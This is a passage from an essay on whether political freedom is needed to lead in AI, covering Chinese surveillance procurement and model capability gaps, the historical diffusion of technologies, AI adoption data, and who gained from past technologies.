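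Police bought more facial recognition after unrest. When unrest in a district rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. But a fast-growing city might have more protests and spend more on technology for unrelated reasons, so the researchers used weather as a nearly random cause of unrest. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city protest too. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, their combinations, and whether there was unrest elsewhere that day. When the analysis used only the unrest these predicted, the estimated effect on purchases was larger, at 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

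The purchases seem to have reduced unrest. Weather that favoured unrest produced about 25% less of it where police had one standard deviation more facial-recognition contracts, and about 50% less where they had also bought more cameras to use with the technology. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies made no clear difference, which suggests that the result doesn't just reflect better-run cities.

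Beraja and colleagues tracked companies' software output before and after their first police contract in a place that had recently had above-average unrest. Two years after winning the contract, a company had produced about 10 more software products than expected, a rise of 48.6 percent. About half of the extra products, such as a system that recognises shoppers, were for commercial customers. The likely reason is that a company that trains its software on police records can reuse what it learns in products for shops and banks. An autocracy that watches its citizens closely thus supplies data that a government bound by privacy law could not easily provide.

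To test whether any government contract would have helped as much, the study compared these companies with others whose first contract came from a non-police agency in an equally restless place. Those with police contracts produced nearly 10 more products. When the researchers allowed for company size and contract value, the difference fell to 4, with a standard error of 3.8, so it could easily be zero. They reply that a contract helps a company partly through its value, so this adjustment removes some of the effect they want to measure. When they used the weather to identify restless places, the difference was still about 4, but the standard error fell to 1.7. The evidence is therefore fairly good that police contracts help companies, but weaker that they help much more than other contracts do.

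Police contracts also roughly tripled the likelihood that a company began to export, an increase of 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points. The researchers treat exporting as a sign of frontier technology. But few companies exported, with only 176 deals in total, and the calculation gave more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so a few large ones could account for much of the result. Exports may also depend more on the buyers than on the quality of the technology. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, especially in years of unrest. A better sign of quality is an accuracy test run by an American government agency, in which Chinese companies took the first four places.

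A more basic limit is that the study counts products, most of which the researchers call "micro-inventions" rather than "macro-inventions", terms they take from Mokyr. A slightly better camera system for a car park counts as much as a breakthrough. The results held when they counted only new products and major upgrades, but even a major upgrade is usually a small invention. Modern image recognition owes more to a neural network built at the University of Toronto in 2012 than to products like these. But one of the next big steps did happen in an unfree country. In 2015 four researchers in Beijing devised residual networks, which add shortcuts between layers so that very deep networks can learn. Today's language models still use such shortcuts. The researchers worked for Microsoft, so on a list like Kornai's the invention would appear under an American company, much like Rubik's cube.

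Beraja and colleagues found that companies without contracts suffered no measurable harm, and they attribute the gains to repression itself rather than to better property rights or a stronger rule of law. Their study is thus direct evidence that AI can advance without institutional progress, at least in small steps and in a field where the government is eager to buy the technology. However, they do not think that repression is the main source of China's AI innovation, or that AI is the main reason for its political stability. They also could not check whether the money and talent that went into facial recognition would have achieved more in another branch of AI.

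### How far behind Chinese models are

Language models are a harder test, because an autocrat has reasons to fear some of what they can do. A model that answers any question can discuss events that the censors want people to forget. Yet Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai have built some of the world's best models, and they release many of them with open weights, so anyone can download and run them.

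Unfree states have not led overall in AI. Epoch AI found that every model at the top of its capabilities index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American, and that the best Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months. In May 2026, CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

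Two months later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked above the best public American models in a test of building web pages, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 estimated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the US frontier on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. K3 does well on tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, which make up more than half of the Artificial Analysis index. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than an American model seven months older.

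The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and American government testers also found K3 far behind at hacking, although it beat every other open-weight model. CAISI warns that its estimate of K3's cyber skill rests on a single benchmark with 41 tasks. Still, hacking is one of the abilities that most affect the balance of power, so a country that has caught up in web design may still be behind in the areas that matter most to a government.

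Newspapers often give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage, which makes it look smaller. Caixin Global (2026) put it at 2.7 percent in April, citing Stanford University's AI Index. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's figure of 6 percent for June, and the state newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent in October. These figures can be compatible with a lag of several months. On Epoch AI's index, 3 percent of a score of 160 is about 5 points. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so a 3 percent gap would be about four months of progress.

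The gap in months also depends on whether it is measured backwards or forwards. K3 reached a level in July that American models had reached in February, so it was about five months behind. A laboratory still at that level in late November would have been more than nine months behind. The forward measure is how long Moonshot would take to catch up with the current record. Claude Fable 5.2's record of 174 on Epoch's index is about 18 points above the preliminary score that scaling01 calculated for K3. At Moonshot's recent pace of about 14 points a year, closing a gap of that size would take almost 16 months.

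The mood changed between the summer and late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a gap of up to nine months and blamed export controls and a crackdown on copying. The American lead may also be larger than public models suggest, since the leading American laboratories withhold some of their strongest systems. The most reasonable reading of these measures is a lag of four to nine months, with large differences between fields.

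### Chips, copying and private companies

China's lag does not settle whether unfree states can innovate at the frontier, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a free country under the same restrictions would probably fall behind too. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. Its more speculative estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released four months earlier, is about 16 times as many, yet the Chinese model scored only three or four points lower. This suggests that Chinese researchers make good use of the computing power they have, which we would not expect if censorship or fear were crippling them.

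Copying distorts the comparison in the other direction. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's ability without repeating the research. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, although analysts thought greater efficiency also helped explain the progress. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates China's homegrown capability, which comes from its own chips, talent and data, from the capability it derives from the United States through means that include distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and the help researchers get from American models.

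Nobody has measured the two parts separately. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the autumn of 2025, and wondered whether distillation was the reason. But followers usually have an easier time, because the leader has already shown what is possible. Condorcet's point about printed books may also hold for AI models, in which case China's success depends partly on freedom in California.

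China's AI companies also differ from Soviet factories in having the conditions that Kornai thought planned economies lacked. Researchers from Tsinghua University in Beijing founded Z.ai in 2019, and they could try an idea, raise money from patient investors, compete with several rivals and become very rich. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth $65 billion by July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million (CAISI, 2026). Kornai's list therefore gives no reason to expect Chinese AI to fail.

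The Party could still take those rewards away. Beraja and colleagues mention the detention of Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, as a sign that even the most successful entrepreneurs are not safe. They also suggest that AI companies might be safer than others, because a ruler who depends on a steady supply of new surveillance technology has a reason not to rob the people who make it. That reason is weaker for a company that sells chatbots to the public.

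Freedom is not enough to put a country ahead of China in AI. France is a democracy, and American chip controls have not held it back to the same extent, but its best-known AI company, Mistral, has trailed the Chinese leaders. Epoch AI scored Mistral Medium 3 at about 135 and the version of DeepSeek-R1 released the same month, May 2025, at about 142. Money, talent and the size of the home market seem to matter more than the two countries' political differences. Either country might still do better with political freedom than without it.

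### The claim that survives

Unfree states can invent at the frontier, as Soviet rockets and German ammonia synthesis show. But states that forbid private enterprise rarely turn inventions into new civilian products, even when their engineers are excellent. China's AI industry has enough economic freedom that this limit doesn't apply to it.

It is still unclear whether a country needs political freedom to lead a broad technology for years. No Chinese model has led Epoch's index, which is consistent with the claim that freedom is necessary, but the chip shortage could explain this equally well. The clearest evidence against the claim would be a Chinese laboratory leading for two or three years on tests its developers had not seen. Distillation could not easily explain such a lead, because there would be no stronger model to copy. A brief lead on one public benchmark, like K3's in web design,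 is weak evidence.

A fair test of the claim would require Chinese laboratories to have as many good chips as American ones, whether because the controls ended or China's own chips caught up. If they still trailed by the same number of months, politics would become a more likely explanation. The crackdown on distillation offers an earlier but less decisive test. If it works and the supply of chips stays the same, a gap that grows well beyond nine months would mean that much of China's capability was borrowed, while an unchanged gap would mean that Chinese researchers were doing most of the work themselves.

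## How far capability spreads when institutions stay the same

A country that can train a frontier model, or download one, still has to put it to use. With earlier technologies this often took decades, and for much of that time national output hardly changed. Part of the reason is that when few producers have switched, their gains add little to the total. Suppose factories that switch to a new source of power produce 20 percent more from the same inputs. When 5 percent of industry has switched, total output is only 1 percent higher, which is easy to miss in national statistics. The increase reaches 16 percent once 80 percent of industry has switched.

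Owners may also have good reasons to delay adopting a new technology. Suppose an old plant costs $100 a day to run, while a new one would cost $110 a day, $80 to run and $30 to pay for. The owner saves money by keeping the old plant until it wears out. Someone building from scratch would choose the new design, because a new plant of the old type would cost $130 a day. In this example, no law or vested interest is holding the technology back, so better government would not speed its adoption.

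### The electrification of American factories

The economic historian Paul David made electrification the standard example of such a delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). At the time, economists were puzzled that productivity was growing slowly even though firms everywhere were buying computers. David replied that the same had happened with electric motors.

Thomas Edison opened the first central power stations in 1881. At the end of that decade, electric motors still made up less than half a percent of the mechanical power in American factories (David 2000, *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*). Their share was about 5 percent in 1899, 11 percent in 1904, just over 50 percent in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929 (David and Wright 2003, *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*). Productivity took just as long to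 respond. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of industries, so a few lucky inventions can't explain the change.

The delay came mostly from the factories' design. A steam-powered factory drove its machines through heavy overhead shafts and belts. At first, owners kept this equipment and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft for a group of machines (group drive). The large gains came from unit drive, in which each machine had its own motor. Without shafts to support, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with its machines arranged in the order of the work. Managers could also alter one department without stopping the rest. But a firm usually needed a new plant to get these benefits, and many firms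 built one only when investment boomed in the 1920s.

Institutions changed too. Regulation of electric utilities largely moved from towns to states, which helped holding companies raise money for regional networks. The real price of the utilities' power fell substantially from about 1914 to 1917. David and Wright also give much of the credit to the end of mass immigration from Europe, which the First World War interrupted and Congress then closed off. Relative to prices, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher by the early 1920s than a decade before. Employers became choosier about whom they hired and tried harder to keep their workers, which suited the new factories because one careless worker could disrupt a whole line.

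Institutions changed as electrification spread, but it's hard to call all of the changes improvements. State regulation of power networks probably was one. The immigration laws set quotas by national origin, and few people today would call them progress in justice. New rules can therefore speed up a technology's spread without being fairer.

### Arrival and depth of use in different countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers the spread of 15 technologies across 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

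*If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) separates when a technology arrives in a country from how intensively the country uses it. For example, curves of telephone lines over time, relative to the size of each economy, have much the same shape everywhere. Later arrival moves the curve to the right, and less intensive use moves it down. Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, the average delay was 42 years, ranging from 130 years for mechanical spindles to 6 for the internet. Non-Western countries used the technologies about 47 percent as intensively as Western countries, which here include Japan.

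The two gaps moved in opposite directions. The trends that Comin and Mestieri fitted imply roughly these values for technologies invented at the beginning and end of their period:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before arrival, Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Delay before arrival, other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use outside the West, as a share of Western use | 55% | 24% |

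New technologies now reach poor countries almost as soon as rich ones, but poor countries make relatively less use of them. Individual technologies can differ a lot from these trends, especially in how much they are used. Outside the West, the year of invention explains only about a tenth of the variation in use. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in when technologies arrived and how much they were used account for about three-quarters of that increase.

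They don't try to explain why use diverged. Their measure of intensity reflects anything that limits a particular technology, including lobbies that obstruct it and a lack of roads or credit. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that mostly the same countries lead across technologies. This suggests that something general about a country matters, such as its income, schooling or government, but the finding doesn't identify which.

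### Which countries use AI

AI is an extreme case of the first half of this pattern. People in most countries could use a new chatbot online soon after its release, so the delay before arrival has almost disappeared.

The broadest figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. It bases the estimates on anonymous data from its customers' devices, adjusted for each country's internet access and mix of devices. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the worldwide share at 17.8 percent for the first quarter of 2026. The share rose to 18.8 percent in the second quarter, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026).

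| | First half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| North divided by South | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the share of users grew by about a quarter in both, so the ratio barely changed. Much of the gap reflects internet access, which 90 percent of people have in the North and 66 percent in the South. Among internet users, about 31 percent in the North and 23 percent in the South used AI in early 2026. However, Microsoft uses internet access to calculate its estimates, so some of the link between access and AI use comes from the method itself.

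In the first quarter of 2026, AI had spread furthest in the United Arab Emirates, at 70.1 percent, followed by Singapore, at 63.4 percent. Neither does well on the World Bank's indicator of voice and accountability, though both do very well on government effectiveness. They don't fit the idea that AI spreads best in free countries. Norway, Ireland and France, all democracies, came next with just under half. The United States, which trains most of the leading models, was 21st. All five leading countries are rich and have capable governments. Because wealth and capable government usually go together, this ranking can't show which matters more.

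Across all countries taken together, income clearly predicts AI use. Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use its Claude models, found that a country with 1 percent higher income per person has about 0.7 percent higher use of Claude. At that rate, a country ten times as rich would use it about five times as much. But Strauss (2026) reanalysed the data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the relation fails for middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Something besides income must explain why some of these countries use AI much more than others.

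Use is becoming more even within the United States but not between countries. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that the ten states with the highest use accounted for 38 percent of use per person, down from 40 percent in its previous report. The top 20 countries' share rose from 45 to 48 percent. American states share a currency, a language, federal law and fairly similar infrastructure, so we would expect this contrast if national conditions limit the spread. It is weak evidence about institutions in particular, because countries also differ in currency, language and infrastructure.

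Better models sometimes spread faster without help from government. South Korea's share of users rose by 43 percent between the first half of 2025 and early 2026. Microsoft attributes growth in Asia partly to models getting better at local languages, and it noticed a surge in South Korea after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better in Korean. Use rose by 34 percent in Japan, but the cause is less clear because new national policies took effect at the same time.

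Each of these figures either counts someone who once asked a chatbot for a recipe the same as an engineer who uses agents all day, or covers only one company's product. They are therefore better evidence of whether AI has reached a country than of how intensively people there use it, which is where countries diverged with past technologies.

### Use by firms and effects on productivity

Surveys of firms come closer to measuring how deeply AI is used. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20 percent of EU businesses with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5 percent a year earlier. The share ranged from about 5 percent in Romania to 42 percent in Denmark, and was about 8 percent in Poland. Yet Microsoft estimates that about 31 percent of people in both Poland and Denmark used AI in early 2026. Danish firms seem to find it much easier to build AI into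 their work than Polish firms do.

Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the survey question is worded. In late 2025, about 10 percent of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI in producing goods or services. When the bureau began asking about use in any business function instead, the figure rose to about 17 percent.

Experiments and workplace studies have found clear gains on particular tasks. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents and found that an AI assistant helped them resolve 15 percent more problems per hour. Gains across a whole job are smaller. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect and found that users saved about 3 percent of their working time. The two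 results are compatible. A worker who solves 15 percent more problems per hour spends 13 percent less time on each, and if such tasks take up a fifth of the working day, the worker saves 2.6 percent of it.

Gains have been harder to find at the level of the firm. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed executives at almost 6,000 firms in four rich countries for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70 percent of the firms used AI, a much higher share than in official surveys, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected a gain of 1.4 percent over the next three. Most of the period they looked back on came before AI agents could do long tasks reliably, so their answers are a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do for a firm.

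Software development has changed fastest. In the first quarter of 2026, developers uploaded code to GitHub, the main site for sharing it, 380 million times, 78 percent more than a year earlier. More uploads don't necessarily mean more useful software, but the increase suggests that an industry can change its habits within a year when its work is already digital and a computer can test the results.

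### From test results to paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduces a benchmark that avoids one weakness of ordinary benchmarks by testing AI agents on freelance projects that somebody paid for. The projects come from fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compared each agent's work with what a professional had delivered for the same project. An agent's score is the share of projects on which its work was at least as good as the professional's.

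In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent at a high effort setting, as Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21 percent. The 2025 argument that models did well on tests but could hardly do paid work no longer holds.

A customer might benefit from an agent long before it succeeds every time. Suppose a freelancer charges $600 for a project, while running an agent costs $20 and checking its work costs $100. If the agent fails, the customer then hires the freelancer.

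| Agent's success rate | Expected cost of trying the agent first |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 + 0.975 × $600 = $705 |
| 21% | $120 + 0.79 × $600 = $594 |
| 41.3% | $120 + 0.587 × $600 = $472 |

At these invented prices, trying the agent first saves money only if it succeeds more than a fifth of the time. A customer who ignored agents in 2025 could sensibly adopt them a year later, under the same laws and habits. Gradual growth in capability can therefore produce quite sudden growth in use.

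But a freelance project is unusually easy to hand over, because the client has already written a brief, collected the files and decided what to accept. Most work inside a firm relies on unwritten background and depends on colleagues, which may be why none of the models that Hong tested on Epoch's own tasks met the standard for an employee. The index shows that AI can do a growing share of work that has been prepared like a freelance project, but how much more work firms will prepare this way depends on how they are organised.

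Many forecasters expect AI to change daily life slowly. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, about 80 percent of respondents in each group expected 2030 to look much like 2026. However, someone could give that answer and still expect quite large changes in some occupations. If respondents reasoned from how slowly electricity and computers spread, as many people do, their agreement adds little to the historical evidence. The forecast depends on whether the obstacles that slowed those technologies will also slow AI.

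### Whether agents can do the reorganising

AI could plausibly spread faster than electricity did. A firm can subscribe to a model in an afternoon and cancel it the next month, without rebuilding its premises. The firm mostly has to reorganize its information and who has authority over what, and AI agents can do some of that work. They can move records between databases, write the software that connects old systems, and answer staff questions about new procedures.

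How much time AI agents save an institution depends on how much of the work is left to people. Suppose an insurer needs five years to reorganise how it handles claims: two for software and records, and three for deciding who may approve a payment, negotiating with staff and satisfying its regulator. If agents do the technical work in two months, the whole change takes a little over three years. That is a large saving, but even a far better agent could cut only two more months. To save more than that, the insurer would have to give agents some authority to decide, which its managers, staff and regulator would have to allow.

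New firms could avoid these negotiations by designing their work around AI from the beginning. The history of electrification supports this argument, because the large gains came from new plants rather than from motors added to old ones. Yotzov and colleagues also found that younger firms were more likely to use AI. If such firms began with 1 percent of an industry, they would have more than half of it within six years if their share doubled every year, or within twelve if it doubled every two years.

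The first of these paths would be much faster than electrification, and nothing in the technology rules it out. But in banking or medicine, where a new firm needs a licence and customers care about its reputation, doubling every year would be exceptional. The reply is most convincing for work that needs no licence and that a firm can sell online and check easily, such as programming, translation and design. The best evidence that it applies more widely would be new firms taking large shares of an industry like insurance or construction. None of the surveys above shows this yet.

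David faced a similar objection, that computers were spreading too fast to be compared with electric motors. He calculated that computers' share of the services firms got from their equipment grew by about 26 percent a year from 1979 to 1997. The share of factory power from motors that drove individual machines and tools grew at almost exactly the same rate from 1899 to 1914. AI could still spread faster, since neither motors nor the computers of that time could help with their own installation.

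### Which barriers better institutions would remove

The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* lists weak institutions as one of several barriers to AI adoption, along with poor electricity, connectivity, data, skills and management. Better government would help with some of these much more than others.

| Barrier | Kind | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt about who pays for an AI system's mistakes | Legal | Clear liability rules |
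| Licences that reserve work for doctors or lawyers | Legal | A change in the law, with possible risks to the public |
| Jobs and approvals designed around people | Organisational | Managers' effort, or competition from new firms |
| Staff who lack the skills | Organisational | Training, and better schools over many years |
| Usable equipment that AI can't work with | Physical | Time and investment |
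| Unreliable electricity or internet | Physical | Money and competent public administration |

Of these barriers, institutional progress would help most with the first and last, unclear liability and poor infrastructure. A hospital that can't tell whether it or the developer would be liable for a wrong diagnosis may reasonably refuse to use a model, and a legislature or court could settle the question without making patients less safe. In the Global South, 11 percent of people have no electricity and about a third have no internet access. Extending a grid takes a state, democratic or not, that can plan, borrow and keep contractors honest.

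Licences are a harder case, because some protect patients and others mainly protect the incomes of people who already hold them. A well-governed country would keep only the licences that protect patients. It might still adopt AI in medicine more slowly than a badly governed country that lets anyone sell a diagnosis, so fast adoption is not always a sign of good institutions.

Government has less influence over the organisational barriers. It cannot legislate how an insurer divides its work between clerks and agents. Competition law can help indirectly, by making it easier for new firms to enter and for customers to switch to them. Even with excellent institutions, equipment that still works, as in the factories of 1900, would mostly stay in use until its owners had a reason to replace it.

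## Who gained from past technologies, and who gains from AI

Factories and cotton gins spread quickly once owners could profit from them, but the people who worked with them often waited decades for a share of the gains, and some never got one. Historians disagree about how long the delays were and what ended them. In three of the four cases below, production or technology advanced. The fourth, the Black Death, is a useful contrast to AI because it suddenly made workers scarce, whereas AI may make labour more plentiful.

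### British wages in the Industrial Revolution

In 1845 Friedrich Engels, Karl Marx's collaborator, described English factory towns in which output soared and workers stayed poor. The economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' Pause* (2009). His figures for Britain are:

| | 1780 to 1840 | 1840 to 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker | 46% | 90% |
| Growth in real wages | 12% | 123% |

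If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30 percent higher in 1840 than they were. Some workers did much worse than average. The earnings of handloom weavers, who competed directly with the new machines, fell by more than half in the first decades of the nineteenth century.

Allen's explanation is mostly economic. The new machines made capital more valuable, so the rate of profit doubled between 1800 and 1840. Owners saved much of their profit and used it to build more factories. By the middle of the century they had enough capital to make full use of the new technology, and wages began to rise with productivity. By this explanation, the pause would have ended even if Parliament had done nothing.

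Parliament had helped employers. It banned trade unions from 1799 to 1824 and kept grain expensive with the Corn Laws from 1815 to 1846. Until 1875 a worker who broke a contract by leaving could go to prison. Suresh Naidu and Noam Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* (2013) that after Parliament abolished this penalty, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted the most workers, so the law had held down pay. But wages had begun to catch up in the 1840s, and most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, so political reform can't explain the whole recovery.

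Other historians doubt that the pause was as severe as Allen thinks. Gregory Clark's wage index, published in 2005, rises faster than the one Allen used. Nicholas Crafts, in *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (2022), accepts that living standards lagged behind output but denies that owners took the difference. His argument depends on prices. Suppose a mill worker makes 10 yards of cloth a week, which sell for 2 shillings each, and receives half of the 20 shillings. Machines then raise her output to 15 yards, but competition cuts the price to 1 shilling and 4 pence, so the cloth still brings in 20 shillings and she still gets 10. If the price of bread hasn't changed, she can't buy any more of it, although she produces 50 percent more cloth and still receives half the revenue. Her extra output has gone to people who buy cloth, many of them abroad.

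Crafts concludes that labour's share of national income changed little. If he is right, early industrial Britain is a poor example of machines shifting income from workers to owners, though workers still waited a long time for higher living standards.

### The cotton gin and American slavery

In 1793 Eli Whitney built the cotton gin, a machine that pulled the sticky seeds out of short-staple cotton, the kind that grew well across most of the American South. A person could clean about a pound a day by hand and about fifty with the gin. American farms grew about 1.5 million pounds of cotton in 1790 and about 2 billion in 1860. Over the same period the number of enslaved people in the United States rose from about 700,000 to nearly 4 million. Owners and traders moved roughly a million of them from the older states to the cotton frontier, often separating families.

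The cotton gin made enslaved workers more valuable, which in a free labour market would have raised their wages. Because they were legally property, the price of a field hand in New Orleans roughly tripled instead, and the owners collected the gain. Secure property rights, which economists usually count among good institutions, protected the owners' claim. The US Constitution also required free states to return people who escaped.

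Historians dispute how much the gin itself contributed. British mills' demand for cotton and the seizure of Native American land were also necessary, and Angela Lakwete's *Inventing the Cotton Gin* (2003) shows that people had used other gins for centuries. Historians disagree more fiercely about why enslaved people came to pick more cotton. Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode found that the amount each person picked in a day rose about fourfold between 1801 and 1862. They attribute the increase mainly to better varieties of cotton, while Edward Baptist, in *The Half Has Never Been Told* (2014), attributes it to torture and rising quotas. Baptist also traces almost half of American economic activity in 1836 to cotton grown by enslaved people. Olmstead and Rhode reply that he counted the same output several times, and that the crop itself was worth about 5 percent of national income.

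The South could grow cotton without slavery, and by about 1880 it was growing more than it had before the Civil War. But slavery was still profitable in 1860, and there was no sign that market forces would end it. It ended through the war, which killed at least 600,000 soldiers, and a constitutional amendment in 1865. Most Black southerners could not safely vote for another century.

### Death rates in industrial towns

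Wages don't measure everything industrial workers lost. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated in 1998 that life expectancy at birth in large British provincial cities fell from about 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. It did not clearly pass its 1820s level until the 1870s. People kept moving to these cities for the higher wages, and many died of diseases that spread through crowded housing and foul water.

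Thomas McKeown, a doctor and historian, argued in *The Modern Rise of Population* (1976) that death rates eventually fell because people could afford better food. That would mean economic growth was enough to lower them. Szreter replied in *The Importance of Social Intervention in Britain's Mortality Decline* (1988) that growth had made the cities deadlier for decades, and that death rates improved when town councils paid for sewers and clean water. An act of 1848 had allowed towns to do this, but small property owners, who paid the local taxes and dominated the elections, often refused. Szreter thinks that wider voting rights from the late 1860s helped overcome their resistance. An act of 1875 then required councils to provide sanitation.

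The fall in urban deaths is linked less strongly to democracy than to sanitation. Jonathan Chapman attributed a large part of the fall between 1861 and 1900 to spending on infrastructure. But he found in *Democratic Reform and Opposition to Government Expenditure* (2018) that extending the vote could also slow such spending, because poorer voters disliked the taxes. Part of the delay also came from ignorance, since most doctors did not accept until late in the century that germs cause disease.

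Studies of American cities disagree about how much clean water reduced deaths. David Cutler and Grant Miller (2005) credited it with nearly half of the fall in deaths in major cities in the early twentieth century. When Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees corrected and extended the data in 2022, they found a much smaller effect. Sanitation probably saved many lives in Britain, where the cities had been exceptionally filthy, but nobody can say with confidence how many.

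### The Black Death and serfdom

The plague of the 1340s killed 30 to 50 percent of Europe's people. Nagar and Eaves (2026), in *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?*, retell Acemoglu and Robinson's account of what followed. Workers became scarce and could ask for more. Lords in eastern Europe used their power to hold pay down, while lords in the west did not, so serfdom grew stronger in the east and weakened in the west.

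Western lords did try to keep workers from gaining after the plague. An English statute of 1351 capped wages at their pre-plague level, but employers who needed workers broke it, and tenants could run away to a town or another estate. By the mid-fifteenth century a labourer's daily pay bought about twice as much as before the plague, and by 1500 serfdom had almost vanished from England.

The economist Evsey Domar explained in 1970 why a shortage of labour can also make workers less free. Suppose a worker adds 6 bushels of grain a week to an estate before the plague and 10 after it, when there is more land per person. Free workers could bargain for nearly all of that. A lord who can force tenants to work for 5 bushels saves about 1 bushel a week on each of them before the plague and about 5 after it. If guarding each tenant and catching runaways takes 3 bushels a week, the lord gains from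 force only after the plague. If nearby towns shelter runaways and that figure rises to 6, he doesn't gain in either period. Scarcity raises both what workers can demand and what lords gain by coercing them, so whether workers benefit depends on how easily they can leave.

In a 1976 article that started a long controversy, Robert Brenner argued that population could not explain the outcome, because the same loss of people had opposite effects in east and west. But the losses may have differed. Adam Izdebski and colleagues (2022) studied ancient pollen from 261 sites and found that farming continued or even expanded in much of Poland, which suggests that the plague killed fewer people there. The legal restrictions also came long after the plague. Poland first tightly restricted peasants' movement in 1496, and Russia fully bound its serfs to the land only in 1649. In Poland, profitable grain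 exports may have mattered more than the plague. It is safer to say that scarce labour did not protect eastern peasants than that the plague caused their serfdom.

### Delay, scarcity and political change

The American case shows that technology can make large gains without progress in justice. For nearly seventy years, cotton transformed world trade while the number of enslaved people grew almost sixfold. British industry is a less stark example. A boy who started weaving in 1795 would have been 60 in 1840, when wages began to catch up with output, so a gain that looks widely shared over a century could still come after most of a person's working life was over.

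Gains were usually shared widely after political change, as with emancipation and the sewers. But in Britain after 1840 and in England after the plague, much of the sharing came from rising demand for labour. This helped only people who could legally refuse one employer and go to another. Demand for labour also rose in Mississippi, but the workers there gained nothing from it.

These cases are famous partly because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often technology leaves people behind. Some gains reach the poor without reform. Lower prices, for example, brought cotton clothes to households on every continent.

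### Jobs since ChatGPT

AI has not yet reduced overall employment in any country with good data. People trying to start a career in work that AI does well seem to have lost most. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. They followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

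After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. This left their employment in the exposed occupations 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. The gap had been 15 percent a year earlier. Older workers showed no such gap, and employment in the whole sample rose by 6 percent.

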